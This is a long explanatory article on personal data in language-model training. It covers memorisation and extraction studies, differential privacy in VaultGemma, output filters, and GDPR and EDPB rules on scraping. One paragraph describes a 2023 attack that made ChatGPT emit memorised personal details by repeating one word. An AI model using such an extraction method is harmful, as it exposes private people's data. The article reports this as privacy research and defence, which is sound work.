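cue = (longest string shared by prompt and answer) / (length of answer)
```

Marta's address has 19 characters. If the prompt includes the line with her username, fellrunner_marta84, the prompt and the address share the seven characters "marta84", so the cue is 7/19, or 0.37. If an earlier post in the thread had already given the whole address, the cue would be 1, and reproducing the address would show only that the model can copy from the prompt.

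The team tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers correctly. The cue averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. When the team counted only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the share of email addresses completed correctly fell to nearly zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits.

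This criticism of the Pythia figure is fair, since the study's main results don't separate prompts that give the answer away. But it doesn't show that models memorise almost nothing. An address can be both easy to guess and memorised, and Luo and colleagues' rule excludes such cases. They also chose pages with one name, one email address and one phone number, which may favour contact pages that occur only a few times in the corpus.

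In other tests, the prompt contained no clue. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes prompting GPT-J, a 2021 model trained on the Pile, 5,000 times with a blank email header. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. The model probably reproduced these addresses because staff addresses recur in many of the headers. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without clues, such as a request to list some personal email addresses, and found very few real ones in about 328 million generated tokens.

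In 2023, researchers extracted personal data from ChatGPT by having it repeat one word many times until it began to produce other text, some of it from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs checked contained memorised personal details. Of the outputs with something that looked like a personal detail, 85.8% contained a real one. The prompt was a single repeated word, so it could not have supplied clues to these details.

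### Newer models

Nazare and colleagues gave models 200 tokens from Common Crawl pages in the Pile and checked whether the next words included the right Twitter handle, email address or phone number. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the right one for the largest model in three of the model families they tested.

| Model | Released | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
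|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2021 | 11.3% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 2024 | 6.1% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 6.6% | 7.0% | 9.5% |

The newer models reproduced fewer details, though neither Meta nor Alibaba has confirmed training on these pages. Phone numbers leaked most as a share of attempts. Nazare and colleagues describe them as the type that leaks least, but they ranked types by the number of leaks and tried three times as many handles as phone numbers. The high leak rate for phone numbers contradicts the Pythia result. Near-identical fax numbers in the prompts may be part of the reason, since the team did not control for such clues.

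They then translated the prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German. With French prompts, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 90% as many handles as with English ones, 59% as many email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers. A search for a sample of the translations found none online, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Nazare and colleagues conclude that the models link memorised details to meaning as well as to exact wording. However, a close translation also keeps names and web links, which help a model guess a handle. Paraphrasing the English prompts reduced leaks of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of their original level.

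Google tests its own models differently. For its open Gemma models, it prompts with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checks whether the output matches the next 50, allowing differences of up to 10%. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that memorisation has fallen from one generation of Gemma to the next. For Google's larger models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports finding no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised. That is encouraging, but a test that looks only for long memorised passages would miss an email address reproduced correctly in a sentence that is otherwise wrong.

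None of these tests would detect the most sensitive thing in Marta's post. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposes looking for facts instead of strings, and defines a fact as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as (the midwife in Velm, diagnosis, multiple sclerosis). A model could learn that link from a post even if a filter had masked the name and email address. Whether such a model is personal data is a legal question. A model probably has only a small chance of learning a fact mentioned once on one forum, but it is more likely to learn a detail that local news sites and neighbours repeat.

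### Removing some people's details can expose others

Filters and deletion requests both assume that removing one person's details leaves everyone else no worse off. Borkar and colleagues tested this by inserting email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on this text. They then prompted it with 25,000 random ten-token sequences from Common Crawl and searched the replies for the inserted addresses.

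In the removal experiment, researchers deleted every address the model had revealed from the training data, retrained from the same starting point and ran the same prompts again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but others did. The researchers repeated this until no more addresses appeared, after the fourth retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining always involves some chance, so the team also retrained five models without deleting anything. In every trial, the models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than these five did. The team proposes that this happened because the new addresses were already close to being memorised. The original model gave them unusually high probabilities, similar to those of the addresses that were revealed first.

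Adding addresses had a larger effect. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the same pool, from 10% to 100%. With sampling limited to the 40 most probable tokens, the model trained on half of the pool revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of it revealed 283. The addresses in the first tenth, which every model had seen, appeared up to about 7.5 times as often in the output of the model trained on the whole pool.

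Later training can also make a model reveal details it saw earlier. In one experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after further training on other data. Removing training text that contained similar names kept all but ten of them hidden. Testing a model right after it trains on a corpus can therefore miss addresses that become extractable after the next round of training.

These were small models given further training on small datasets full of email addresses, so the effect may be weaker when a model learns from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Still, the two results support filtering broadly before training over deleting addresses one at a time. A broad filter removes the addresses that would surface once others were deleted, and leaving fewer addresses in the data lowers the risk for those the filter missed. Retraining without the deleted data is the strictest form of machine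 unlearning. The team did not test methods that take less computation by changing a finished model.

### Deduplication

Removing duplicates is the easiest way to reduce memorisation, and most developers already do it to save compute. It helps with text that many sites copy, such as a leaked list. But Borkar and colleagues inserted each address only once, and the models still memorised some of them, so deduplication alone would not have prevented those leaks.

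Deduplication also removes only repeated pages or passages, so it can miss a personal detail that recurs in different texts. If Marta signs 200 different posts with her email address, no two pages match, and the corpus keeps all 200 copies of the address. An email filter would mask them, so the two methods are worth combining.

### Differential privacy

Filters depend on recognising personal details, but differential privacy does not. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a limit on how much any one part of a dataset can change the result of a computation. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and any set of outcomes S:

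```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
```

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. The unit could be a document, a person or a piece of text, and the guarantee means little unless the reader knows which.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with a billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in training can make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model that had never seen Marta's post would produce her email address once in a million attempts, a model trained on one sequence containing it would do so at most about once in 135,000.

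The training software works out how each sequence in a batch would change the model, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn patterns that many sequences share, but the noise mostly hides a detail that appears in only one. The method needs very large batches, about 518,000 sequences each for VaultGemma. Google's 50-token test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every other Gemma model.

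The limit applies to a detail that appears in one sequence. If the detail appears in k sequences, the factor becomes e^(kε), so the limit weakens quickly as k grows. The table starts from the same one-in-a-million chance and ignores δ where it is too small to matter.

| Sequences with the detail | Largest possible increase | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 1 in 135,000 |
| 2 | 55 times | 1 in 18,000 |
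| 3 | 403 times | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 22,000 times | 1 in 45 |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | No limit |

These are the most that the guarantee allows, and actual leaks are likely to be much rarer. But someone who posts regularly can easily appear in seven sequences. Even a single page can appear in that many, because VaultGemma's training mixture repeated documents from some sources up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

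They recommend making the user the unit where it is clear which data belongs to whom. A company could do this with its customers' messages, but on the open web someone would first have to connect every page by or about the same person. Marta's posts might be under several usernames, and Jonas appears in a post that he didn't write.

Privacy also costs quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a similar Google model without differential privacy, and with GPT-2.

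| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also uses the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, an older generation.

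The lower accuracy on factual questions is also a privacy problem. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. The share fell to 33.8% with an ε of 16 and to 31.6% with an ε of 8, about the same as before the extra training. The private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn, and they learned a fact only if it recurred several times. A private model asked about Marta is therefore less likely to reveal her diagnosis, but it may invent another one.

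### Output filters

A developer can also check a model's replies before the user sees them. One method, MemFree, compares the text with the training data as the model writes and blocks any word that would complete a sequence stored from that data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tests it on models trained on the Pile. MemFree reduced both exact copies and near-copies, but some near-copies remained.

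Pattern filters on replies have the same weaknesses as pattern filters on a corpus. Some personal details in the 2023 ChatGPT outputs were written in forms like "sam AT gmail DOT com", which an ordinary email pattern would miss. A filter that blocked every phone number would also block the pharmacy's real number. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the only protection for details still in it is the difficulty of extracting them.

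## On what legal basis can scraped personal data be used under the GDPR?

A developer needs a legal basis for copying web pages, cleaning them and training on them, unless it can show that its corpus is anonymous. Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The GDPR has no general exemption for information that anyone can read online, so a developer needs a basis for using Marta's post even though she put it on an open forum. Private companies that scrape text for AI usually rely on legitimate interests.

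The EDPB explains how that basis applies to scraping in its draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026. It took comments until 30 October, so details may still change. Guidelines don't bind courts, but the EDPB is made up of the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, so developers can expect those regulators to follow the guidelines.

The draft covers private organisations that scrape outside sources, or reuse scraped datasets, to train generative AI. It leaves out public bodies, companies' use of their own customers' data, and organisations that scrape only to supply datasets to others. Common Crawl seems to belong in the last group. The GDPR can still apply to it, but the draft's detailed guidance is for companies that train on its archive.

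### Who needs the basis

The controller needs the legal basis, and one corpus can have several controllers. To identify them, regulators look at who actually decides why and how to process the data, whatever the parties' contract says.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| A developer hires a firm to scrape and gives it written instructions on sources and types of data | The developer is the controller, and the firm is generally its processor |
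| A developer trains on a dataset that another organisation scraped for its own purposes | Each is the controller for its own part |
| Two organisations decide together to build a model and agree what to collect, then one scrapes and the other trains | Both are jointly responsible for the scraping and the training |

Training on an existing open corpus usually fits the second row. The organisation that scraped the pages is not, in principle, responsible for what a developer later does with them, but the developer can't rely on the scraper's legal basis. A company that downloads FineWeb, for example, must make its own assessment of billions of pages. The EDPB admits that neither party may be able to work out exactly whose data a scraped dataset contains, but it still expects the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance.

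### Why consent rarely works

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages and usually can't reach them. It could reach Marta, because her post contains her email address. She could consent to the use of her own details but not Jonas's, and the post gives no way to contact him. If she later withdrew consent, the model would already have trained on her post.

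Developers can't treat publication as consent. The EDPB points out that people are sometimes unaware that their data is online, and that someone who posts on an open page has not agreed to scraping for a particular purpose. The lack of a robots.txt file to keep crawlers out doesn't count as consent either.

The other bases seldom fit. Marta has no contract with the developer, no law requires a company to train a language model, and the public-task basis is mainly for public bodies. That leaves legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's.

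### Interest and necessity

The first condition is easy to meet. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real instead of speculative. The EDPB has already accepted building a conversational agent as an example, so a company that wants to build a chatbot and sell access to it should qualify. If a company developing a general-purpose model doesn't know yet what customers will do with it, the board recommends stating the aim of the development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or outside use.

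Necessity is harder to establish, because the developer has to show that using the personal data serves its aim and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The board suggests that narrower collection criteria may be crucial, and that pseudonymised or synthetic data may be another option.

How strict the necessity test is depends on the type of detail. A model doesn't need Marta's real email address to learn how people arrange to go running, and many corpora already mask addresses, so it is hard to argue that keeping them is necessary. Masking all names, however, would also remove public knowledge. That justifies keeping the names of politicians and novelists, but not the name of a midwife in Velm. For private people's names, the developer can still argue that no inexpensive filter reliably separates them from public ones. That argument gets weaker as filters improve, so a corpus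 that met the necessity test in 2023 might not meet it in 2028.

Developers usually generate synthetic data with a model trained on scraped text, so the question of necessity comes up again for that earlier model.

### Collecting less

Data minimisation, a separate principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, limits personal data to what is necessary. The EDPB says this principle doesn't forbid training on large volumes of data, but it wants developers to assess what they need before scraping. Its draft distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows criteria such as language or topic, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler keeps following links. Untargeted scraping carries a greater risk that the controller won't know what it has collected.

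The table sets the board's steps against the published recipes described earlier.

| When | Step | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Consider synthetic data | Rare, though the Olmo team rewrote some Reddit posts as questions |
| Before | Set precise criteria and list what the sources contain | Most start from whole Common Crawl snapshots |
| Before | Leave out unneeded types of data, such as bank transactions and locations, where they can be separated | Dolma dropped pages with many pattern matches, but only after collection |
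| Before | Leave out sites that typically hold such data, or that mainly minors use | Blocklists cover spam and adult sites |
| Before | Leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping | Apertus's makers removed sites that had blocked AI crawlers |
| During and after | Filter out details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers | FineWeb and GlotCC mask email and IP addresses but keep phone numbers |
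| After | Replace real data with synthetic data where feasible | Common Corpus inserts fictitious values |
| After | Anonymise or pseudonymise where feasible | StarCoder 2 numbers the participants in a conversation |

Each step has a precedent, but none of these corpora was built using all of them. The clearest gap is phone numbers, which the board names as an example of what a pattern should catch. Avoiding false matches, the reason given for GlotCC, is a weak excuse, since masking some part numbers by mistake does a corpus little harm. The board's draft sets no minimum recall or precision, so a developer can't tell from it how good a filter has to be.

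The GDPR's accuracy principle fits language models less well than it fits databases. The EDPB recommends using reliable and official sources, such as a government registry, timestamping all data, and spot-checking facts. These steps make sense for a database of company directors, but a model trained only on registries would not learn how people talk, and nobody can check whether someone named Jonas coaches on Tuesdays. The board also applies the principle to a model's output if its makers expect it to produce personal data. A chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number as a clinic's would be a problem even if every number in its training corpus were correct.

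### Weighing the interests

The third condition is a balancing test, which weighs the developer's interest against the interests and rights of everyone whose data it uses. The EDPB counts people's interest in controlling what happens to information they published for another purpose. It also describes a chilling effect, in which people may censor themselves if they expect a company to collect everything they write. Part of this worry is that someone could use a model, especially one with web search, to identify people who meant to post anonymously. The experiments on Hacker News users show that this is already possible for some people.

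The interests of the people whose data is scraped weigh more when the data is more private, as with locations, finances and children's data. They also weigh more when developers collect more data, cover more people or scrape more indiscriminately. The board adds that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and tells them to consider how likely each harm is, given their safeguards. A model is unlikely to memorise a diagnosis that appears once on one forum, but the harm to Marta could be serious if it did, so the developer has to weigh both the likelihood and the severity.

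Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's Example 4, people who upload data to an open platform can reasonably expect third parties to scrape it to develop AI, because the platform doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. In Example 5, users can't reasonably expect scraping, because the platform blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and states that it doesn't allow the use of its users' data for AI.

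Most websites fall between these two cases. The running forum has probably never told its members anything about AI, and many posts in old Common Crawl snapshots were written before chatbots trained on the web were widely known. The board says that, as a rule of thumb, people who make data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it, though they can't always expect every use by every company. Someone who knows that search engines will list her post may not have foreseen that a model would be trained on it. The type of site also matters, as does whether the person is a child or a public figure. A developer's privacy notice doesn't create an expectation by itself.

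### Measures that change the balance

If the people's interests come out ahead, the developer can add safeguards and weigh again. The EDPB lists nine kinds, including:

- excluding publications that could put particular people at risk of abuse or violence
- excluding pages behind a login, and open pages whose reach people don't realise, such as a directory in which anyone can look up a home address
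- limiting collection by date
- publishing an updated list of scraped sites
- letting people object before collection, for instance through an opt-out list
- deleting unnecessary personal data quickly, or replacing direct identifiers with placeholders for training
- reducing memorisation, for instance by deduplication

In Example 6, an organisation that collects many public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. In Example 7, an organisation builds a text model only from freely accessible sources in which people have manifestly made the content public. It excludes copyrighted material unless the rights holders have left it open to text mining, limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. In that case, the balancing test "may generally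 be considered as met".

Example 7 is the closest the draft comes to practical instructions, but no web-wide corpus could follow it literally, because people on the web constantly write about other people. Marta made her post public, but Jonas, whom it mentions, didn't. A developer who left out every page that mentions a third person would lose most news, local history and conversation. Regulators will presumably accept less than this example requires, but the draft doesn't specify how much less.

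The board also says that a safeguard counts only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires. Yet excluding sensitive sources, pseudonymising data and deleting unnecessary data appear both on this list and among the minimisation steps. The draft acknowledges that excluding sources serves both purposes but does not explain how to tell an extra measure from a compulsory one. A developer who cites masking email addresses as a safeguard may be told that the GDPR already required it. Deduplication, an opt-out list and tests for memorisation seem more likely to count.

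### Health data collected by accident

Balancing interests doesn't lift the Article 9 prohibition on processing special-category data, such as Marta's diagnosis. A large enough corpus will contain such data, so the developer needs one of Article 9's exceptions as well as an Article 6 basis. At the lower rate that Minamoto and colleagues found in Japanese web text, nearly five million of 10 billion pages would link a named person to a sensitive fact. Japan's category of sensitive data overlaps only partly with Article 9's, but the order of magnitude is enough to show the difficulty.

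One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Marta wrote about her diagnosis on an open forum, so a developer could argue that the prohibition doesn't apply to her post. The Court of Justice interpreted the exception strictly in a 2023 case about Meta, requiring the person to have clearly chosen to make the data available to the general public. Marta probably made that choice, but the exception would not apply if a neighbour had written about her illness instead. Software that processes billions of pages can't reliably distinguish between these cases.

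For this reason, the EDPB turns to a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others* (C-136/17). Four people in France wanted Google to remove links to pages about them from the results for their names. One of the pages mentioned an applicant's former role in the Church of Scientology, which is data about religion. The court refused to exempt search engines from the prohibition on processing sensitive data, but held that it applies to them only within the framework of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the prohibition applied when the engine listed a page in response to a search for someone's name, and only after that person had asked for a check. Google did not have to examine the whole web in advance.

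The board considers that this reasoning can be relevant to AI training if four conditions hold:

1. The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. The special-category data is only incidental and residual, and the developer doesn't process it on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the dataset contains such data, and therefore to avoid collecting it.
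4. The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the data from spreading.

The fourth condition includes at least the following:

| Stage | Minimum measures |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out special-category data and exclude sites that typically contain it |
| After collection | Delete what remains as soon as it comes to light, including after a plausible request from the person |
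| During development | Test the model, make extraction difficult by current standards, and filter its output |
| In use | Monitor the output constantly, block any such data that appears, and consider machine unlearning in the longer term |

The first condition is the most doubtful. Search engines and AI developers both copy the web in bulk without singling anyone out, which supports the comparison. But a search engine links to the original page and can quickly remove the link, while a developer can't cleanly remove text from a model trained on it, as the board notes when it weighs the consequences of training. The draft doesn't specify which similarities are enough, and it warns that the judgment is not a general exemption from Article 9.

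The second condition is strict because the board defines residual data as data that gets through despite measures to prevent its collection. A developer whose pipeline has no step to exclude health data therefore can't call Marta's diagnosis residual, and none of the published recipes for web pages has such a step.

The third condition becomes harder to meet as detectors improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of sensitive details in a test on synthetic records, so a company with a large budget can no longer easily argue that assessing its dataset is impossible. At that rate, a filter would still miss more than a million of the five million pages, and those would be residual in the board's sense. A developer that buys a better filter to meet the second condition could therefore weaken its claim to meet the third. The most workable reading is that the third condition refers to whatever the best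 available filter can't find, which matches the board's demand that developers keep up with the state of the art.

The duty to monitor a model's output falls on whoever runs the model as part of a system, and a developer that has published the weights can't make other users do it.

If the argument from *GC and Others* fails and no exception applies, the board concludes that scraping the data is unlawful, even if the developer did not want that data.

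### Marta's post under these rules

Suppose the forum is open, doesn't block crawlers and has never mentioned AI to its members. A developer takes the thread from Common Crawl.

| Question | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the data public? | She did | Marta did |
| Could they expect AI training? | Arguably, since she posted openly, though nobody told her | Hardly, as he may not know that the post exists |
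| Is there special-category data? | Yes, her diagnosis | No |
| What lifts the prohibition? | Probably her own decision to make it public | Nothing needed |
| What does the developer need to keep? | Neither her email address nor her username | Not his name |

A developer who masks names and contact details, removes duplicate pages, tests the model for memorisation and lets people object has a reasonable case for relying on legitimate interest to use this post. A developer who trains on the raw page has a weak case, mainly because they can't convincingly show that doing so is necessary. The result would change if the forum blocked crawlers, since the board wants developers to exclude such sites entirely.

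If Marta had added that Jonas was recovering from cancer, the thread would contain health data about him that he had not published himself. The developer would then have to rely on *GC and Others* and meet all its conditions because of one sentence that no pattern filter could find.

### Too strict or too lenient?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, wants stricter rules, and there is a good argument for them. Under legitimate interest, the developer weighs its own interests against those of the people whose data it scrapes, and those people usually don't know that their words have been copied. An opt-out list helps only people who hear about it, and the one the EDPB describes requires them to identify themselves. Marta would have to tell an AI company that she is fellrunner_marta84, a connection she may want to keep private.

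The GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases, so a regulator who required it in every case would remove an option that the legislature provided. Defenders of relying on legitimate interests usually argue that a consent requirement would end web-scale training by private companies in Europe, since they can't ask everyone. Critics can fairly reply that a practice doesn't become lawful because obeying the law would be inconvenient. They would do better to challenge how well developers balance their interests against those of the people in the data. A developer should have to produce its balancing assessment, with measured miss rates for its filters, instead of a paragraph in a privacy policy.

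Scraping companies and some lawyers, by contrast, find the reliance on robots.txt, or the demands as a whole, unworkable. They have a point that robots.txt is a poor sign of what people expect, because site owners write the file and most users never see it. A forum might block AI crawlers to sell its archive, or leave them unblocked because its volunteer administrator has never heard of them. The EDPB partly allows for this by giving a block more weight where users know about it. It also counts a block against scraping without treating the lack of one as proof of consent.

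The draft also does not address whether a site's block covers pages archived before the block was added. For example, a site may have added its block in 2024, after Common Crawl had archived its pages for a decade. The Apertus project applied later blocks to older snapshots, which removed about 8% of its English tokens. That is a real loss, but it is hard to call such a rule unworkable when a publicly described project has followed it.

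The requirement to filter special-category data is more burdensome. A tagger that recognised health data tied to a person might well cost more than the $350,000 estimated earlier for a small tagger, so the draft may favour the large companies that hold the most data.

The French regulator, the CNIL, had already taken a similar approach in guidance of June 2025. It accepted legitimate interest as a basis for scraping, on conditions that include setting precise collection criteria and excluding sites that block crawlers. A company that follows the French guidance should recognise most of the EDPB's minimisation steps.

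### The AI clause that came back

While the regulators drafted guidelines, the European Commission proposed changing the law. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 included a new Article 88c, which would allow organisations to use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. A Council of the EU paper also lists a new exception to the prohibition on processing special categories of data, Article 9(2)(k).

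The member states first rejected Article 88c. Their compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The revised text of 21 May left it out too. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the May draft deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including Article 88c. Much of what remained of those reforms moved to EDPB guidance and to recitals, which help interpret a law but are not binding.

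The governments went further than the regulators had when they rejected the clause. Agence Europe reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, in a joint opinion issued in February, favoured Article 88c as long as it came with safeguards. Other accounts describe the opinion as hostile to the Omnibus, and the two bodies did oppose a different part of it, the proposed new definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

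The clause returned in September in a draft by the Irish government, which was chairing the Council's work. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, published the leaked text, in which Article 88c had become Article 88 bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, objects that the Irish draft dropped the Commission's exclusion of children and its protections on minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

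Some governments also resisted. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. The next draft included the right to object under Article 21, which several countries had pressed for. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October.

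### Would Article 88 bis decide the balance in advance?

noyb argues that it would. On its reading of the agreed text, the law would automatically assume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it uses data "in the context of AI". This would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company and to chats from decades ago. Cornelißen reads the same text differently. It allows processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and since the balancing test is part of that provision, the test survives.

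The second reading is more convincing on the central point. A clause that refers to Article 6(1)(f) brings in all three of its conditions, including necessity and balancing, unless it expressly removes them. The GDPR's recital on direct marketing is a precedent. It describes marketing as something companies may do for a legitimate interest, but companies that rely on it still have to meet the necessity and balancing conditions.

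But noyb's concern doesn't depend on the word "automatically". ETUCE accepts that the test would formally remain, but fears that recognising AI development by name would create a presumption in its favour. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, by a network of digital-rights groups, makes the same criticism of the clause. The worry is fair, because regulators would no longer be able to question whether developing AI is a legitimate interest, though they rarely do so anyway. They might also hesitate to find that people's rights outweigh an activity the legislature has just endorsed in an article, which carries more weight than a recital.

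Unlike the rules on direct marketing, the clause does not let people stop the processing simply by objecting. Under the ordinary right in Article 21, they have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's version had offered an unconditional right to object to AI processing, which would have been a substantial concession to the people concerned.

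noyb dismisses the Council's references to objection and safeguards as empty, since both duties exist already. That is largely right for scraping, because Article 21 already applies to processing based on legitimate interest. It is less right for AI in general. According to Cornelißen, the safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing whatever its legal basis, and at present people can't use Article 21 against processing based on a contract, for example.

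The Council's exception for special categories would probably change more for developers than Article 88 bis itself. As Cornelißen describes it, the exception covers only data that a company did not deliberately collect and that remains in the training corpus as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

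The proposed rule resembles the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*, but it doesn't require training to resemble a search engine. Developers could therefore rely on a rule instead of an analogy that a court might reject. A duty to delete whatever data they find could discourage them from looking for it, so much would depend on whether the final text also requires them to search, as the EDPB's conditions do.

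Some people who want easier rules for AI dislike this approach. White cites an op-ed in which Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, argues that the Commission's original proposals "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

### The vote and what comes next

noyb writes that the Council approved the AI clause, Article 88 bis, with German support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council position, along with Austria and Estonia. Both are probably right, because the vote was on the whole package, not on Article 88 bis alone. Germany's reported complaints concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. On AI, Germany had pushed for looser rules, and in September noyb had published a German proposal that it described as a massive liberalisation for AI companies.

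The European Parliament is more openly divided. The two members leading its work on the Omnibus disagree about the proposal's purpose, according to Ströbele Romero. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants a real deregulation agenda and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

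The clause has no legal effect until Parliament, whose position is due in February 2027, agrees on a text with the Council and the Commission. A developer that trains on scraped text this winter has to carry out the balancing test under the current Article 6(1)(f) and has no AI-specific exception to Article 9.

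## Can people find out, object and have their data removed?

A developer that relies on legitimate interest still has to tell Marta that it is using her data, give her a copy if she asks, consider any objection, and in some cases delete what it holds. These duties are hard to fulfil because Marta doesn't know which companies have copied her post, and a company that has masked it doesn't know that she wrote it.

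### Who tells Marta?

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and on what legal basis, where the data came from, and what rights they have. *Informing data subjects*, from the French regulator CNIL, sets the limit at one month after the organisation retrieved the data. Where the data is particularly sensitive, the CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between telling people and training on their data, because they can do much less about its use once the model exists.

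Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception if informing people individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB tells developers to compare that effort with the effect on people of not being told. Developers make this comparison for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. The table compares the draft's two examples with Marta's case.

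| | Example 2 | Example 3 | A web corpus with Marta's thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 in a closed group | Millions |
| Age of the posts | Up to 20 years | Up to two years | Mixed |
| Direct identifiers | None | Full names, email addresses, participant IDs | Often, including her username and email address |
| What the developer owes | A public notice | A message to each person | Probably a public notice |

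A web corpus is much closer to Example 2, so Marta should not expect a message. But the developer in that example also excludes pages where people are directly identifiable, and Marta's page gives an email address. The draft does not say whether masking the address afterwards would be enough.

Emailing every address in the corpus wouldn't reliably notify people, even though bulk email is cheap and C4 contains only about nine million addresses. Many of them are dead or belong to businesses, and a message from an unknown company saying that it holds your data looks like a scam. The developer would have to build a mailing list from details it is supposed to be removing. Emailing also wouldn't reach Jonas, whose address isn't in the post.

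The draft says only that organisations working outside archiving, research and statistics should not rely on the exception routinely, and its Example 2 is about an AI developer. Privacy World, a blog by lawyers at the firm Squire Patton Boggs, therefore goes too far in reading the draft as essentially reserving the exception for those three purposes. The blog's other criticism, that the exception leaves people with only a notice on the company's website "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one", is harder to answer.

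The more precisely the notice lists its sources, the more useful it is to Marta. The EDPB requires developers to list as many as they reasonably can and to explain what they have left out. It recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses, with the dates of collection. Marta could then search for the running forum's address to see whether it was scraped. Such a list should be easy to produce, since corpora like C4 and FineWeb already store the addresses. She would still have to check a separate list for every company that might have trained on the forum.

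### Finding one post among billions

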